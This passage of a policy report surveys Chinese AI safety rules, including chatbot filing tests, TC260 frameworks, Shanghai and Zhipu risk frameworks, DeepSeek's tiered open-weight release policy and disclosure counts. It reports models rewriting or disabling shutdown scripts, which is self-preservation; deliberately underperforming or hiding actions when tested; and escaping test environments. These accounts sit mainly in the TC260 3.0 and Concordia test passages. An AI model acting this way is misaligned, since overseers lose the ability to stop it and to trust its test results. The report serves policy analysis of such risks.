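The start-up next draws 300 questions that the model should refuse. The model refuses 288 of them, or 96%, just above the required 95%. Finally, the start-up draws 300 questions that the model should answer. The model refuses 21 of these, or 7%, which is above the 5% limit. It therefore fails, because a model must meet every requirement for output safety. The start-up has to retrain the model until it refuses no more than 15 of the 300, and should then repeat the other tests in case the retraining has made the model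 too permissive.

The pass rates are averages across all the risks, so a model can pass while failing completely on one of them. Suppose the main bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 50 about terrorism. A random draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that answered those 25 badly and every other question well would score 97.5%. The refusal bank needs only 20 questions on terrorism out of 500, so a draw of 300 would include about 12. If the model answered those 12 and refused the rest, it would score 96%, and both scores would be high enough to pass.

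A failure rate of up to 10% may be tolerable for copyright violations or clumsy stereotypes, but it would be far too high for instructions on growing a pathogen, where one good answer could be enough to cause harm. The company also writes its own test questions, although outside evaluators can use the standard too. CSET, the Georgetown University think tank that translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, doubts that the stricter provisions are enforceable while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The standard calls for a new in-house assessment after every important update, but a company that releases a model every few weeks has little time to carry one out.

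### What the process does not reach

The 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer can therefore train a model and use it internally for months without filing anything, for instance as an agent that writes code and runs experiments on the company's own computers. Loss of control could begin during such internal use.

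The exemption matters even more for open weights. In a 2025 article in the journal *Science*, Chinese legal and industry experts explained that the country's rules focus on service providers and exempt both research and the open-sourcing of models. Staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek co-wrote the article, according to issue 23 of AI Safety in China. If the start-up published its weights for anyone to download instead of launching a chatbot, it would not have to file. Another company that used those weights to run a public chatbot in China would be the service provider and would have to do the assessment itself.

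The largest developers usually run services in China as well as publishing weights, so some version of their models goes through the process. But a downloaded copy may not behave like the version that passed, since its user may have removed the refusals. For models that run on a user's own device, the national standard calls for a local security module with keyword lists and regular updates. AI Safety in China suggests that this could apply to some open-source models, but finds it unclear how anyone would enforce it.

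The *Science* article acknowledged that misuse of open models could create "extreme risks", recommended more caution with frontier models, and urged Chinese developers to give better evidence of their safety measures. In a separate essay in May 2025, the legal scholars Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin proposed that open-source developers receive exemptions only if they meet certain conditions, including releasing models on a non-profit basis and publishing model cards and risk assessments. The non-profit condition alone would probably exclude DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which all sell access to their models.

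The process also leaves out most frontier risks. An early technical document for the national standard mentioned deception, self-replication, and the ability to create malware or biological and chemical weapons. The drafters removed this reference before publishing the draft standard, and the final version does not include it either. The question banks may still include some questions about weapons under terrorism or illegal content. But the tests record only whether the model refused or gave an acceptable answer, so they do not measure dangerous capabilities. CAICT and other Chinese bodies test some models for severe risks, but the standard does not require companies to take part.

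### How frontier risks entered official documents

Chinese officials have written much more about frontier risks since 2024, though mostly in documents that do not bind companies.

| Document | Date | Status | Treatment of severe AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, new article on AI | October 2025 | Binding, but with no new duties for developers | Calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks in general |
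| TC260 guide to emergency response | September 2025 | Advisory | Brief references to cyberattack |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Advisory | Makes preventing loss of control a principle |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Advisory | Describes models that resist shutdown, deceive evaluators or launch cyberattacks |
| Comprehensive AI law | Announced November 2026 | Not yet law | Content undecided |

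The emergency guide from TC260, the national standards committee, is the most practical of these for a company dealing with an accident. It sorts AI incidents into four levels of severity and sets out how a provider should prepare, contain the damage and notify regulators. AI Safety in China found no mention of loss of control in the guide, but suggested the reporting channels could later be used for more serious incidents.

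TC260's main statement on AI risk is its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has updated every year since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that these updates let the Cyberspace Administration keep its influence over AI policy without rushing out new binding rules. Version 2.0 introduced the principle of trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in how the government thinks about AI, according to China Daily. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the same version defined five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it operates. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the framework was not binding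 but could preview future technical standards, and possibly regulations.

TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts so that they could continue a task. The reports also describe models that recognised they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done, and models that broke out of test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model and to trust the results of safety tests. This also casts doubt on China's filing process, in which a company uses a model's test answers to predict how it will behave in public.

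TC260 now treats autonomous cyberattack as a separate risk. An agent with a legitimate goal might decide to attack a computer system because that would help it finish its task. The committee acknowledges that people can remove the safeguards from open models and that nobody can repair the copies, but it also criticises closed models because outsiders find their safety rules hard to audit. Elsewhere it lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, since they could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

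The framework includes guidelines for developers and a scheme for managing the risks of agents. It is advisory, so developers can ignore it without breaking the law. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page TC260 report on agents, which identifies 11 threats, most of them everyday problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. The report recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The article also covers a regulation on AI companions, which is binding. Chinese regulators have so far been more willing to write binding rules for products people already use than for dangers that may come with stronger models.

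Senior figures have warned more explicitly about AI risks, but the statements described here do not require developers to do anything. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping made his first known public reference to loss of control over AI, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, cautioned that this does not show that China's leaders share the concerns of Western alignment researchers. On 10 September, AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. An earlier report from the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises, said that AI could threaten "even human survival" and mentioned its possible misuse for biological and nuclear weapons, according to issue 24 of AI Safety in China. Around 40 Chinese and foreign experts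 contributed to that report, so it is weaker evidence of the government's own view.

### The planned AI law

China has no national law devoted to AI. On 3 November 2026, Caixin reported, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced that the government would speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" one. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. If the new rules do cover the whole life cycle, they could apply to training and internal use, which the filing process does not cover. In Caixin's account, Wang did not mention frontier risks or open weights and gave no date.

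The government has raised hopes of an AI law before. Its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft for submission to the national legislature, but the 2025 plan referred only to legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI. AI Safety in China reported that Zhang Linghan, who led one group of scholars that drafted a model law, argued that the government was changing its approach rather than stalling. She said it would first adapt existing laws and issue small, targeted rules, and only later pass a comprehensive law. November's announcement fits that sequence. Three days after the announcement, the legislature's standing committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among them.

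### Legal duties in Europe and California

EU and California law cover matters that China's filing process mostly leaves out, and Chinese law has no equivalent of the duties they impose. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test for and reduce "systemic risks", protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the official code of practice, which sets out how to comply, write a safety framework, send it to the European Commission's AI Office and publish a summary if needed to manage the risks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and to report on their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also give the state summaries of any assessments of risks from internal model use.

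Chinese developers must wait for a regulator to accept a filing before they launch a chatbot, meet a minimum refusal rate, and keep a list of 10,000 keywords. Neither EU law nor American law, including California's, imposes these requirements. A Chinese regulator can delay a public service before anyone has used it, whereas officials in California mostly depend on what developers publish and report. If the Chinese government added tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks to the filing process, it could already enforce them on public services, but it would need a new rule to cover model weights.

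The EU's rules also apply to Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, and the exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk. A Chinese developer may therefore be legally required to assess frontier risks for its European users but not for its users in China.

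## Written risk frameworks from Shanghai AI Lab and DeepSeek

No Chinese law requires developers to test a model for cyberattack, weapons or loss-of-control risks before publishing its weights. Developers that run such tests follow rules that they or their partners wrote. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute that also trains its own models, produced the first detailed set with Concordia AI. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework came out in July 2025, and version 2.0 followed a year later. It describes a general method that no company has to use. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 is narrower but has more direct consequences, because it sets conditions for what one of China's leading developers will release.

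### Yellow lines and red lines

The Shanghai framework has six stages, in which a developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds for them, analyses the model, decides which level of risk it has reached, reduces that risk, and assigns people to oversee the process. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) summarises version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework and builds on it. According to that summary, version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

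A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is an early warning at a lower level of risk. Together they divide models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer can release the model with standard precautions.
- In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger safeguards and specific authorisation. Version 2.0 suggests checking customers' identities, filtering what goes into and comes out of the API, and overseeing where people use the model.
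- In the red zone, the developer restricts or suspends the model's deployment, and possibly its development.

The framework assigns a model to a zone based on what the model can do (the enabling capability), who might cause the harm (the threat source) and where people use the model (the deployment environment). For example, a model that can write working malicious software poses little risk on the closed network of a security company whose staff use it to test their own defences. The same model poses much more risk as an anonymous public service that criminal gangs can use.

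This is a realistic way to assess harm, but it makes the result harder to check. Two careful evaluators could agree on what a model can do and still put it in different zones if they disagree about who is likely to use it.

### The lab's tests of other companies' models

In July 2025, the lab applied its method to recent Chinese and Western models. The resulting technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research outside human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between models.

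No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. For self-replication and deception, most models were in the green zone, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were in the yellow zone. Most models reached the yellow zone for persuasion because they could influence people effectively. For biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and it called for more detailed study.

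Any framework has to cover what a developer should do when its tests are inconclusive, as the biological result was. A cautious developer would treat the model as yellow until it had better evidence, while one in a hurry could point out that nobody had shown the model to be dangerous. The persuasion result exposes a different weakness, which is that the lab could classify other companies' models but had no power over their release. Yellow-zone models are supposed to have controlled deployment, yet anyone could already download the weights of some leading models of that period.

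The cyberattack result is now out of date, because the leading Chinese open models had come close to closed ones on cyber skills by mid-2026. The lab had already made its tests harder in February 2026, when it published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. This version added more complex attack scenarios, tested how well models persuade one another, and examined "mis-evolution", in which an agent's behaviour gets worse as it adds to its own memory and tools. It reassessed five areas but left out biological and chemical risks, where the first report's conclusions had been least certain.

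### Zhipu and Concordia AI's version for open weights

Most of the yellow-zone measures in the Shanghai framework depend on the developer controlling the model, and the developer loses that control once the weights are public. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Zhipu published Tse and colleagues' companion framework to address this problem. Five of its contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Zhipu.

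Their main conclusion is that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. An open model has no filters to block misuse, and a single release reaches everyone from casual users to well-funded organisations. Casual users do not need the skill to remove a model's refusals themselves, because a professional team can do it once and publish the altered copy.

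Tse and colleagues therefore recommend testing the most dangerous version of a model that someone else could make. Evaluators would retrain the model on harmful examples, edit its weights, and measure what it can do. A developer should publish the weights in full only if the risk from these altered copies is still broadly acceptable. For a yellow-zone model, the alternatives include giving access to vetted researchers, controlling who can download the weights, and offering a hosted service while the developer considers a wider release. They give Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example. If the model is in the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a model is found to be in the red zone only after release, website operators, security teams and others have to limit the damage.

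The framework adds a fourth factor, societal resilience, or a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A model that can carry out a certain cyberattack might be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable next year, once software makers have fixed the flaws the attack exploits. Considering resilience is sensible in principle, but a developer is poorly placed to judge it for every country where people will download its model, and has a commercial interest in overestimating it.

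The scrutiny a model gets also depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release, while one well below them needs only simplified tests. The reasoning is that a release adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Tse and colleagues recognise that this reasoning can fail over time because small increases in danger can add up, and they recommend reviewing the cumulative trend periodically.

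The framework excludes loss of control from its list of risks because it found no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. The exclusion is hard to reconcile with Concordia AI's own test that month, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script far more often without guardrails. One test is not conclusive, but it is a reason to put loss of control back on the list. The framework does keep the Shanghai red line for loss of control.

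This paper is the closest thing to a safety framework that Zhipu has put its name to, but it does not fulfil the promise Zhipu made at Seoul. It offers recommendations to developers in general. It does not commit Zhipu to applying them to the GLM models or state which test results would make Zhipu keep weights private.

### What DeepSeek tests for

DeepSeek used to disclose much less about its safety work. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post cited unnamed sources as saying that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks. DIGITIMES noted that no information was available about the evaluation's scope or timing. Experts told DIGITIMES that Chinese companies were discreet about risk because the authorities are watchful and bad news could damage market confidence.

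DeepSeek's new document, the *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, is 12 pages long and available in the Transparency Center on the company's website. It is a public summary of an internal framework, as 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, explains, so the company may have more detailed rules that it has not published. "Systemic risks" is DeepSeek's term for what this field usually calls frontier risks, and the policy covers four:

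- cyberattack
- chemical and biological risks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale
- loss of control.

DeepSeek defines loss of control broadly, to include a model that replicates or improves itself, deceives, seeks power, resists changes to its goals, or creates or improves AI systems without human direction. Some of these behaviors can be useful. AI companies already want models that help with AI research, so DeepSeek will have to decide how much independence to allow them.

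In each area, evaluators assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, illustrates the difference between the first two with the example of a model that can deceive people but may have no inclination to do so.

That distinction matters most for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. It is less reassuring about misuse of open weights, where the first question matters most because users can train away a model's refusals.

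DeepSeek assesses its hosted services and its open weights separately, and passing one assessment does not clear a model for the other. Before publishing weights, it also tests the model with the service's guardrails switched off. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that every candidate for open release must undergo this test. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the fullest account of the policy, lists the test among the conditions for the middle of three risk tiers. The two accounts are compatible if DeepSeek tests every candidate and formally requires a completed test for riskier ones.

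Testing a model with its guardrails switched off shows how it behaves when someone first downloads it, but not how it behaves after that person has retrained it to comply with harmful requests. Tse and colleagues recommend testing for this too, but neither 程 nor 赵 mentions such a test in DeepSeek's policy. If DeepSeek does not run one, it could underestimate the risk from any model whose safety depends mostly on refusals.

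### The three tiers

DeepSeek next gives the model a tier in each risk area by comparing it with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and with the world's leading models that developers offer only through controlled access, such as an API. The model's overall ranking does not affect these tiers.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety assessment |
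| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse how close the model is to the red lines; apply safeguards strictly, preferring those that still work after release; test without guardrails and consider a staged release; get the ethics committee's explicit approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | No release unless the red-line analysis finds a sufficient safety margin and DeepSeek records it internally; the ethics committee must also approve |

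The rule for L3 puts the burden of proof on those who want to publish the weights, so the weights stay private if the evidence is unclear. At least for the strongest models, this is a better way to handle uncertainty than the Shanghai tests of 2025 provided.

For its red lines, DeepSeek refers to the categories in version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, according to ChinaTechNews. The policy therefore combines a relative scale for determining how much scrutiny a model gets with a set of outcomes DeepSeek considers unacceptable regardless of what other companies release.

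According to 程, evaluators estimating a risk must record its severity and likelihood, how uncertain they are, and why. They also estimate how much danger the release would add to what already exists, and how much successive releases would add together. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek does not go ahead. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that the company can pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

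An AI ethics committee oversees the policy. Its members, of whom there are at least seven, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from DeepSeek's management and from its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of the teams that manage releases.

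That separation is useful because people who have promised a launch date should not also judge the test results. But the committee includes people from both sides, and all its permanent members work for DeepSeek. Some will have spent months building the model they are judging. An outside member with a vote would be a stronger check than an expert the committee may choose to invite.

DeepSeek has promised to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. Each card will include a statement that DeepSeek has assessed the model under the policy, a list of the risks covered, a summary of the results (including any from outside evaluators), and the reasons for releasing the model. Outsiders can check this commitment more easily than any other part of the policy, because a model card without the statement would break it.

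### A worked example

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model that is unusually good at hacking and unremarkable at everything else. To keep the example simple, each risk area has one test scored out of 100, and a single open model holds all four open-weight records. DeepSeek's real assessments would draw on many tests and expert judgement.

| Risk area | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | New model | Tier |
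|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 58 | 74 | 76 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 49 | 66 | 41 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 63 | 70 | 55 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 37 | 52 | 30 | L1 |

The new model averages 50.5, slightly below the strongest open model's 51.8. DeepSeek grades each area separately, and the model is L3 for cyberattack. Graded by its average score, it would be L1 and could be released after the usual checks. DeepSeek cannot release the model's weights for only the three harmless areas, so the cyberattack result determines what happens to the whole model.

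DeepSeek first considers a hosted service. With filters in place, its testers get very little help with attacks, and the company can close the accounts of people who keep trying. It judges the remaining risk acceptable and launches the service. The L3 rule allows this because it restricts only the weights.

The testers then switch off the filters, and the model now breaks into 9 of 12 simulated company networks. Suppose the relevant red line is the ability to disable a well-defended power grid without human help. The model fails at the last stage of every attempt. One expert concludes that the margin is comfortable. Another points out that the model got most of the way, and that a skilled attacker with better tools might succeed. If the committee cannot agree that the margin is sufficient, the weights stay private.

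DeepSeek could also train a weaker version of the model. If that version scored 70 on cyberattacks, it would be L2, and DeepSeek could publish the weights once it had met the conditions for that tier. Or DeepSeek could wait. If, six months later, a rival had published an open model that scored 80 and the best closed model had reached 92, the original model, with its score of 76, would be L1. It could still break into the same nine networks, but it would no longer need a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

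### Why relative tiers can drift

A good argument for letting the tiers move is that keeping a hacking model private protects almost nobody once a stronger one is available to everyone. Withholding the weaker model may even do harm if defenders could have used it to find flaws in their own software. A fixed threshold would eventually stop DeepSeek from publishing models that were years behind the frontier.

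The rule would still require DeepSeek to do a red-line analysis of any release that could raise the ability of the best open model. Such a release must be L2 or L3, because an L1 model is by definition weaker than one that is already public. DeepSeek often competes to have the strongest open model, so many of its own flagships will probably be L2 in at least one area.

But other developers have no obligation to follow DeepSeek's policy. If one of them publishes a dangerous model without much testing, DeepSeek can treat everything below that level as L1. If several companies used the same reasoning, the least careful one could set the standard for the rest. DeepSeek's promise to record cumulative risk should help, but it is unclear what total would lead the company to hold back a model rated L1 in every area.

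Comparing abilities also misses changes in cost. If the strongest open model needs a rack of expensive servers and DeepSeek has a slightly weaker one that runs on a single good computer, DeepSeek's model is L1, even though it would put similar skills within reach of many more people. DeepSeek has a particular reason to consider this, since it is known for making capable models cheap to run. Its evaluators could count the lower cost when they estimate how much danger a release adds, but the tier would not change.

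The L3 boundary depends mainly on which models American companies release. If they keep their strongest models in house, DeepSeek's reference group will lag behind the true frontier and its own models will reach L3 sooner. The same happens if DeepSeek tests a rival's model through an API whose filters block hacking questions, because the rival will look weaker than it is. Both errors make DeepSeek more cautious. When American companies release much stronger models, the boundary moves up and fewer Chinese models reach it. The gap between the best American and Chinese models grew during the autumn of 2026, so L3 may rarely apply for now, except to a model with one exceptional skill.

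### Judgement without publication

According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits. This is partly sensible given the state of the science, because benchmarks become outdated quickly and a developer can train a model to do well on a particular test. A committee can also consider evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. However, its members could persuade themselves to approve a release, which is harder to do when a numerical limit is set in advance.

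DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. It must record the margin internally and summarise the results and reasons in the model card, so a reader might learn that a model stayed "sufficiently" below the red line for cyberattack without learning how DeepSeek measured the distance. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full report on a model's attack skills could help attackers. DeepSeek could still share the analysis with an outside evaluator and publish that evaluator's conclusion, which would reveal little to an attacker.

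程 ends by asking how DeepSeek will quantify the margin and whether it can keep up the tests without guardrails. 刘 concludes that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek faces that conflict directly, because open weights are central to its reputation and the models the policy is most likely to hold back would attract the most attention.

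### DeepSeek's defence of open weights

DeepSeek presents the policy as a way to preserve open release and its benefits while managing the risks of publishing weights. It says that openness is not itself the risk. It argues that open weights aid research, innovation, transparency and control over data, and make users less dependent on any single provider.

If everyone relied on a few closed services, a fault or shutdown at one company would affect all its customers at once. Organisations with their own copies of a model can keep working and adapt it to their own defence, and security teams can build tools that the original developer had no reason to make.

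This passage closely follows the Zhipu and Concordia AI framework published the month before. Both documents give the same five benefits in the same order, ending with the point about a "single point of failure". Either DeepSeek drew on that text or the two documents had a common source. Concordia AI also helped write the Shanghai framework whose red lines DeepSeek uses, and DeepSeek had commissioned it to test V4-Pro. One small organisation has therefore contributed to most of China's published thinking on frontier risk. This makes the documents fairly consistent, but it also means an oversight in one could easily reappear in the others.

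The arguments for openness are strong for ordinary models but weaker for the few that DeepSeek would place in L3. Defenders can use a powerful hacking model just as attackers can, but they need time to fix the flaws they find with it, and a hospital may take months to update its systems. The argument that openness helps defenders hardly applies to biological weapons, since a local copy of a model does not help a hospital produce a vaccine as fast as a pathogen spreads. Tse and colleagues rightly write that the benefits of openness do not determine whether a developer should publish any particular model.

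According to 程, DeepSeek's licence and acceptable-use terms are supposed to cover the harms that the policy identifies. But DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use a model for any purpose. To forbid uses such as weapons development, DeepSeek would have to add conditions or choose a different licence. Even then, the terms would mainly affect companies that worry about being sued.

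### Fixed thresholds in Western frameworks

Western developers began publishing such frameworks earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI released the first ones in late 2023, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading American developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that most such frameworks cover cyberattack, autonomous behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Several developers added manipulation in 2025. DeepSeek's four areas are therefore fairly standard, although they do not include nuclear or radiological weapons.

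The larger difference is in how companies decide that a model is too dangerous. Western developers have generally described an ability and checked whether the model has it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, a model reaches the "high" level for biological and chemical risk if it can give meaningful help to someone with only basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. Because the date is fixed, the threshold doesn't move when rivals release stronger models, whereas DeepSeek's tiers always compare a model with what is currently available.

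Western frameworks also leave some room for adjustment. The same OpenAI document allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

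Such clauses rest on the same reasoning as DeepSeek's tiers, namely that one company's restraint achieves less once others have gone ahead. But OpenAI treats the change as an exception and has promised to announce it, while DeepSeek makes it part of the normal procedure. A competitor's release can move a model from L3 to L1, and DeepSeek does not have to disclose that this is why the model became acceptable. DeepSeek could largely solve this problem by stating in the model card the model's tier in each area and the models it was compared with.

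| | Shanghai framework 2.0 | Zhipu and Concordia AI framework | DeepSeek policy | OpenAI framework (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the level | Yellow and red lines, judged by ability, likely attackers and setting | The same, plus societal resilience; more scrutiny nearer the closed frontier | Comparison with current open and closed models, then red lines | Descriptions of dangerous abilities |
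| Effect of rivals' releases | Indirect | Changes how much scrutiny a model needs | Can change the tier automatically | Company may relax safeguards and must announce it |
| Open weights | Mostly assumes continuing control | Main subject | Separate assessment and conditions | Mainly for hosted models |
| Status | Guidance | Guidance | Company policy | Company policy |

DeepSeek's policy is stronger than OpenAI's on open weights, where DeepSeek's risks are greatest. Its separate approval and tests without guardrails address a problem that companies with mostly closed models can often avoid. OpenAI's policy is stronger on thresholds, because outsiders can use its descriptions of dangerous abilities to argue that a particular model has one. Neither type of document guarantees much by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers' frameworks vary in how often they call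 for tests, how large a safety buffer they leave, and what developers promise to do about a dangerous model, from pausing its development to deleting its weights.

### Other Chinese developers

DeepSeek's policy stands out partly because other Chinese companies have published so little. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, helped to develop the idea of frontier safety policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks, including companies from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates but none from China. The list appears to date from about the end of 2025, based on the versions of the policies it includes.

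| Developer | Position on a published framework | Date |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Published a summary of its own policy | 3 December 2026 |
| Zhipu | Co-wrote recommendations for open-weight developers, without committing itself to them | November 2026 |
| MiniMax | Promised a framework under the Seoul commitments; not on METR's list | February 2025; about the end of 2025 |
| Alibaba, Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent | Not on METR's list | About the end of 2025 |

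The entries for MiniMax, Alibaba, Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent are a year old, and these companies may have published something since. They may also have internal rules, as DeepSeek probably did before December. ChinaTechNews describes DeepSeek's policy as the first in China to specifically cover open-weight releases. If so, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and MiniMax had not published an equivalent by early December 2026, although all three have released weights and compete with DeepSeek for the same users.

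Decisions by Alibaba and Moonshot will affect how well DeepSeek's policy works. If either publishes a stronger model without similar checks, DeepSeek's L1 tier expands to include everything below that model. If they adopt comparable rules, the strongest open model will have undergone a red-line analysis before becoming the standard for everyone else.

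## Safety test results published with new models

In its December 2026 policy, DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model and to state in it that the company has assessed the model's risks. Most earlier Chinese models came with no such card. In October 2026 the California research firm SemiAnalysis reported finding published safety results for only 31 of the 857 releases it reviewed from nine leading Chinese developers.

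### The SemiAnalysis count

SemiAnalysis's report *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier* covers models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. For each release, SemiAnalysis looked for a published safety test result that it could match to that model, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

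A result counted if it came from a test of harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. *Reuters* (2026), a summary of Reuters' coverage by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, quotes this definition. A single toxicity score was therefore enough, but a company's general assurance that it red-teams its models was not.

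| Finding | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Six of the 31 releases are in neither the "before" nor the "after" group, perhaps because SemiAnalysis could not date the results. Another 13 releases are in neither the 31 nor the 813, possibly because their safety claims were too vague to match to a particular version.

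When developers published results after launch, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349, according to *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article on the Russian cybersecurity site SecurityLab. Such a delay matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because thousands of people may have downloaded the model before they could read about its weaknesses. With a hosted service, the developer can still add a filter or withdraw the model.

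The nine sets of results available at launch contain little information about severe risks. Only four described behavioural safety, meaning how the model responds to harmful requests, and only three covered cyberattack or biological capability. Among reasoning models, which tend to be the most capable, 93% of releases had no published safety results. ПРАЙМ reports that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier model with published tests covering cyberattack, biological risks and loss of control together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish such tests.

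### What the count can and cannot show

The count covers only published results, and companies test more than they publish. China's filing process requires an assessment of any public chatbot, but the developer can give the results to officials without publishing them. DeepSeek also commissioned tests of V4-Pro from Concordia AI. Some of the 95% of Chinese models without published results may therefore have been tested. But private results do not help a hospital or software company decide whether to run a downloaded model.

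The denominator is also a problem, because most of the 857 releases must be smaller versions, updates or specialised models. The nine companies averaged about 17 releases each per year, far more than the number of new flagships any of them could train. If a developer tests the largest model in a family of six and publishes the results under that model's name, the other five count as undisclosed.

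Counting only flagships would raise the percentages, but on any reasonable definition of a flagship, most would probably still have come out without published safety results. If the nine companies had released ten flagships each, and all nine results published at launch were for flagships, the share would be 10%. It would reach half only if the companies had released no more than 18 flagships in total, an average of two per company in nearly six years. Zhipu alone released GLM-4.5, GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 between July 2025 and August 2026.

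The finding about results published at any time is less certain. If all 31 results belonged to flagships, the share would be 34% with 90 flagships and more than half with fewer than 62. The share of leading models with published results may therefore be much higher than 3.6%, especially if late publication counts.

Smaller versions still matter for safety because more people can run them. In August 2026, a popular model called Ox Alpha appeared on the platform OpenRouter without its developer's name. Zhipu later confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash and released its 320 billion parameters under the MIT licence, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Its first users could not have looked up the developer's safety results because they did not know who had made the model.

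There is also no Western count made by the same method. Google and Meta have released many small open-weight models too, and counting each one would lower their percentages. American companies have also launched important models without safety documents. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, its name for a long model card, saying the model was not at the frontier. Google published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers on risk assessment, but a comparable percentage cannot be calculated from those grades. The most reliable comparison is between the kinds of tests that companies publish.

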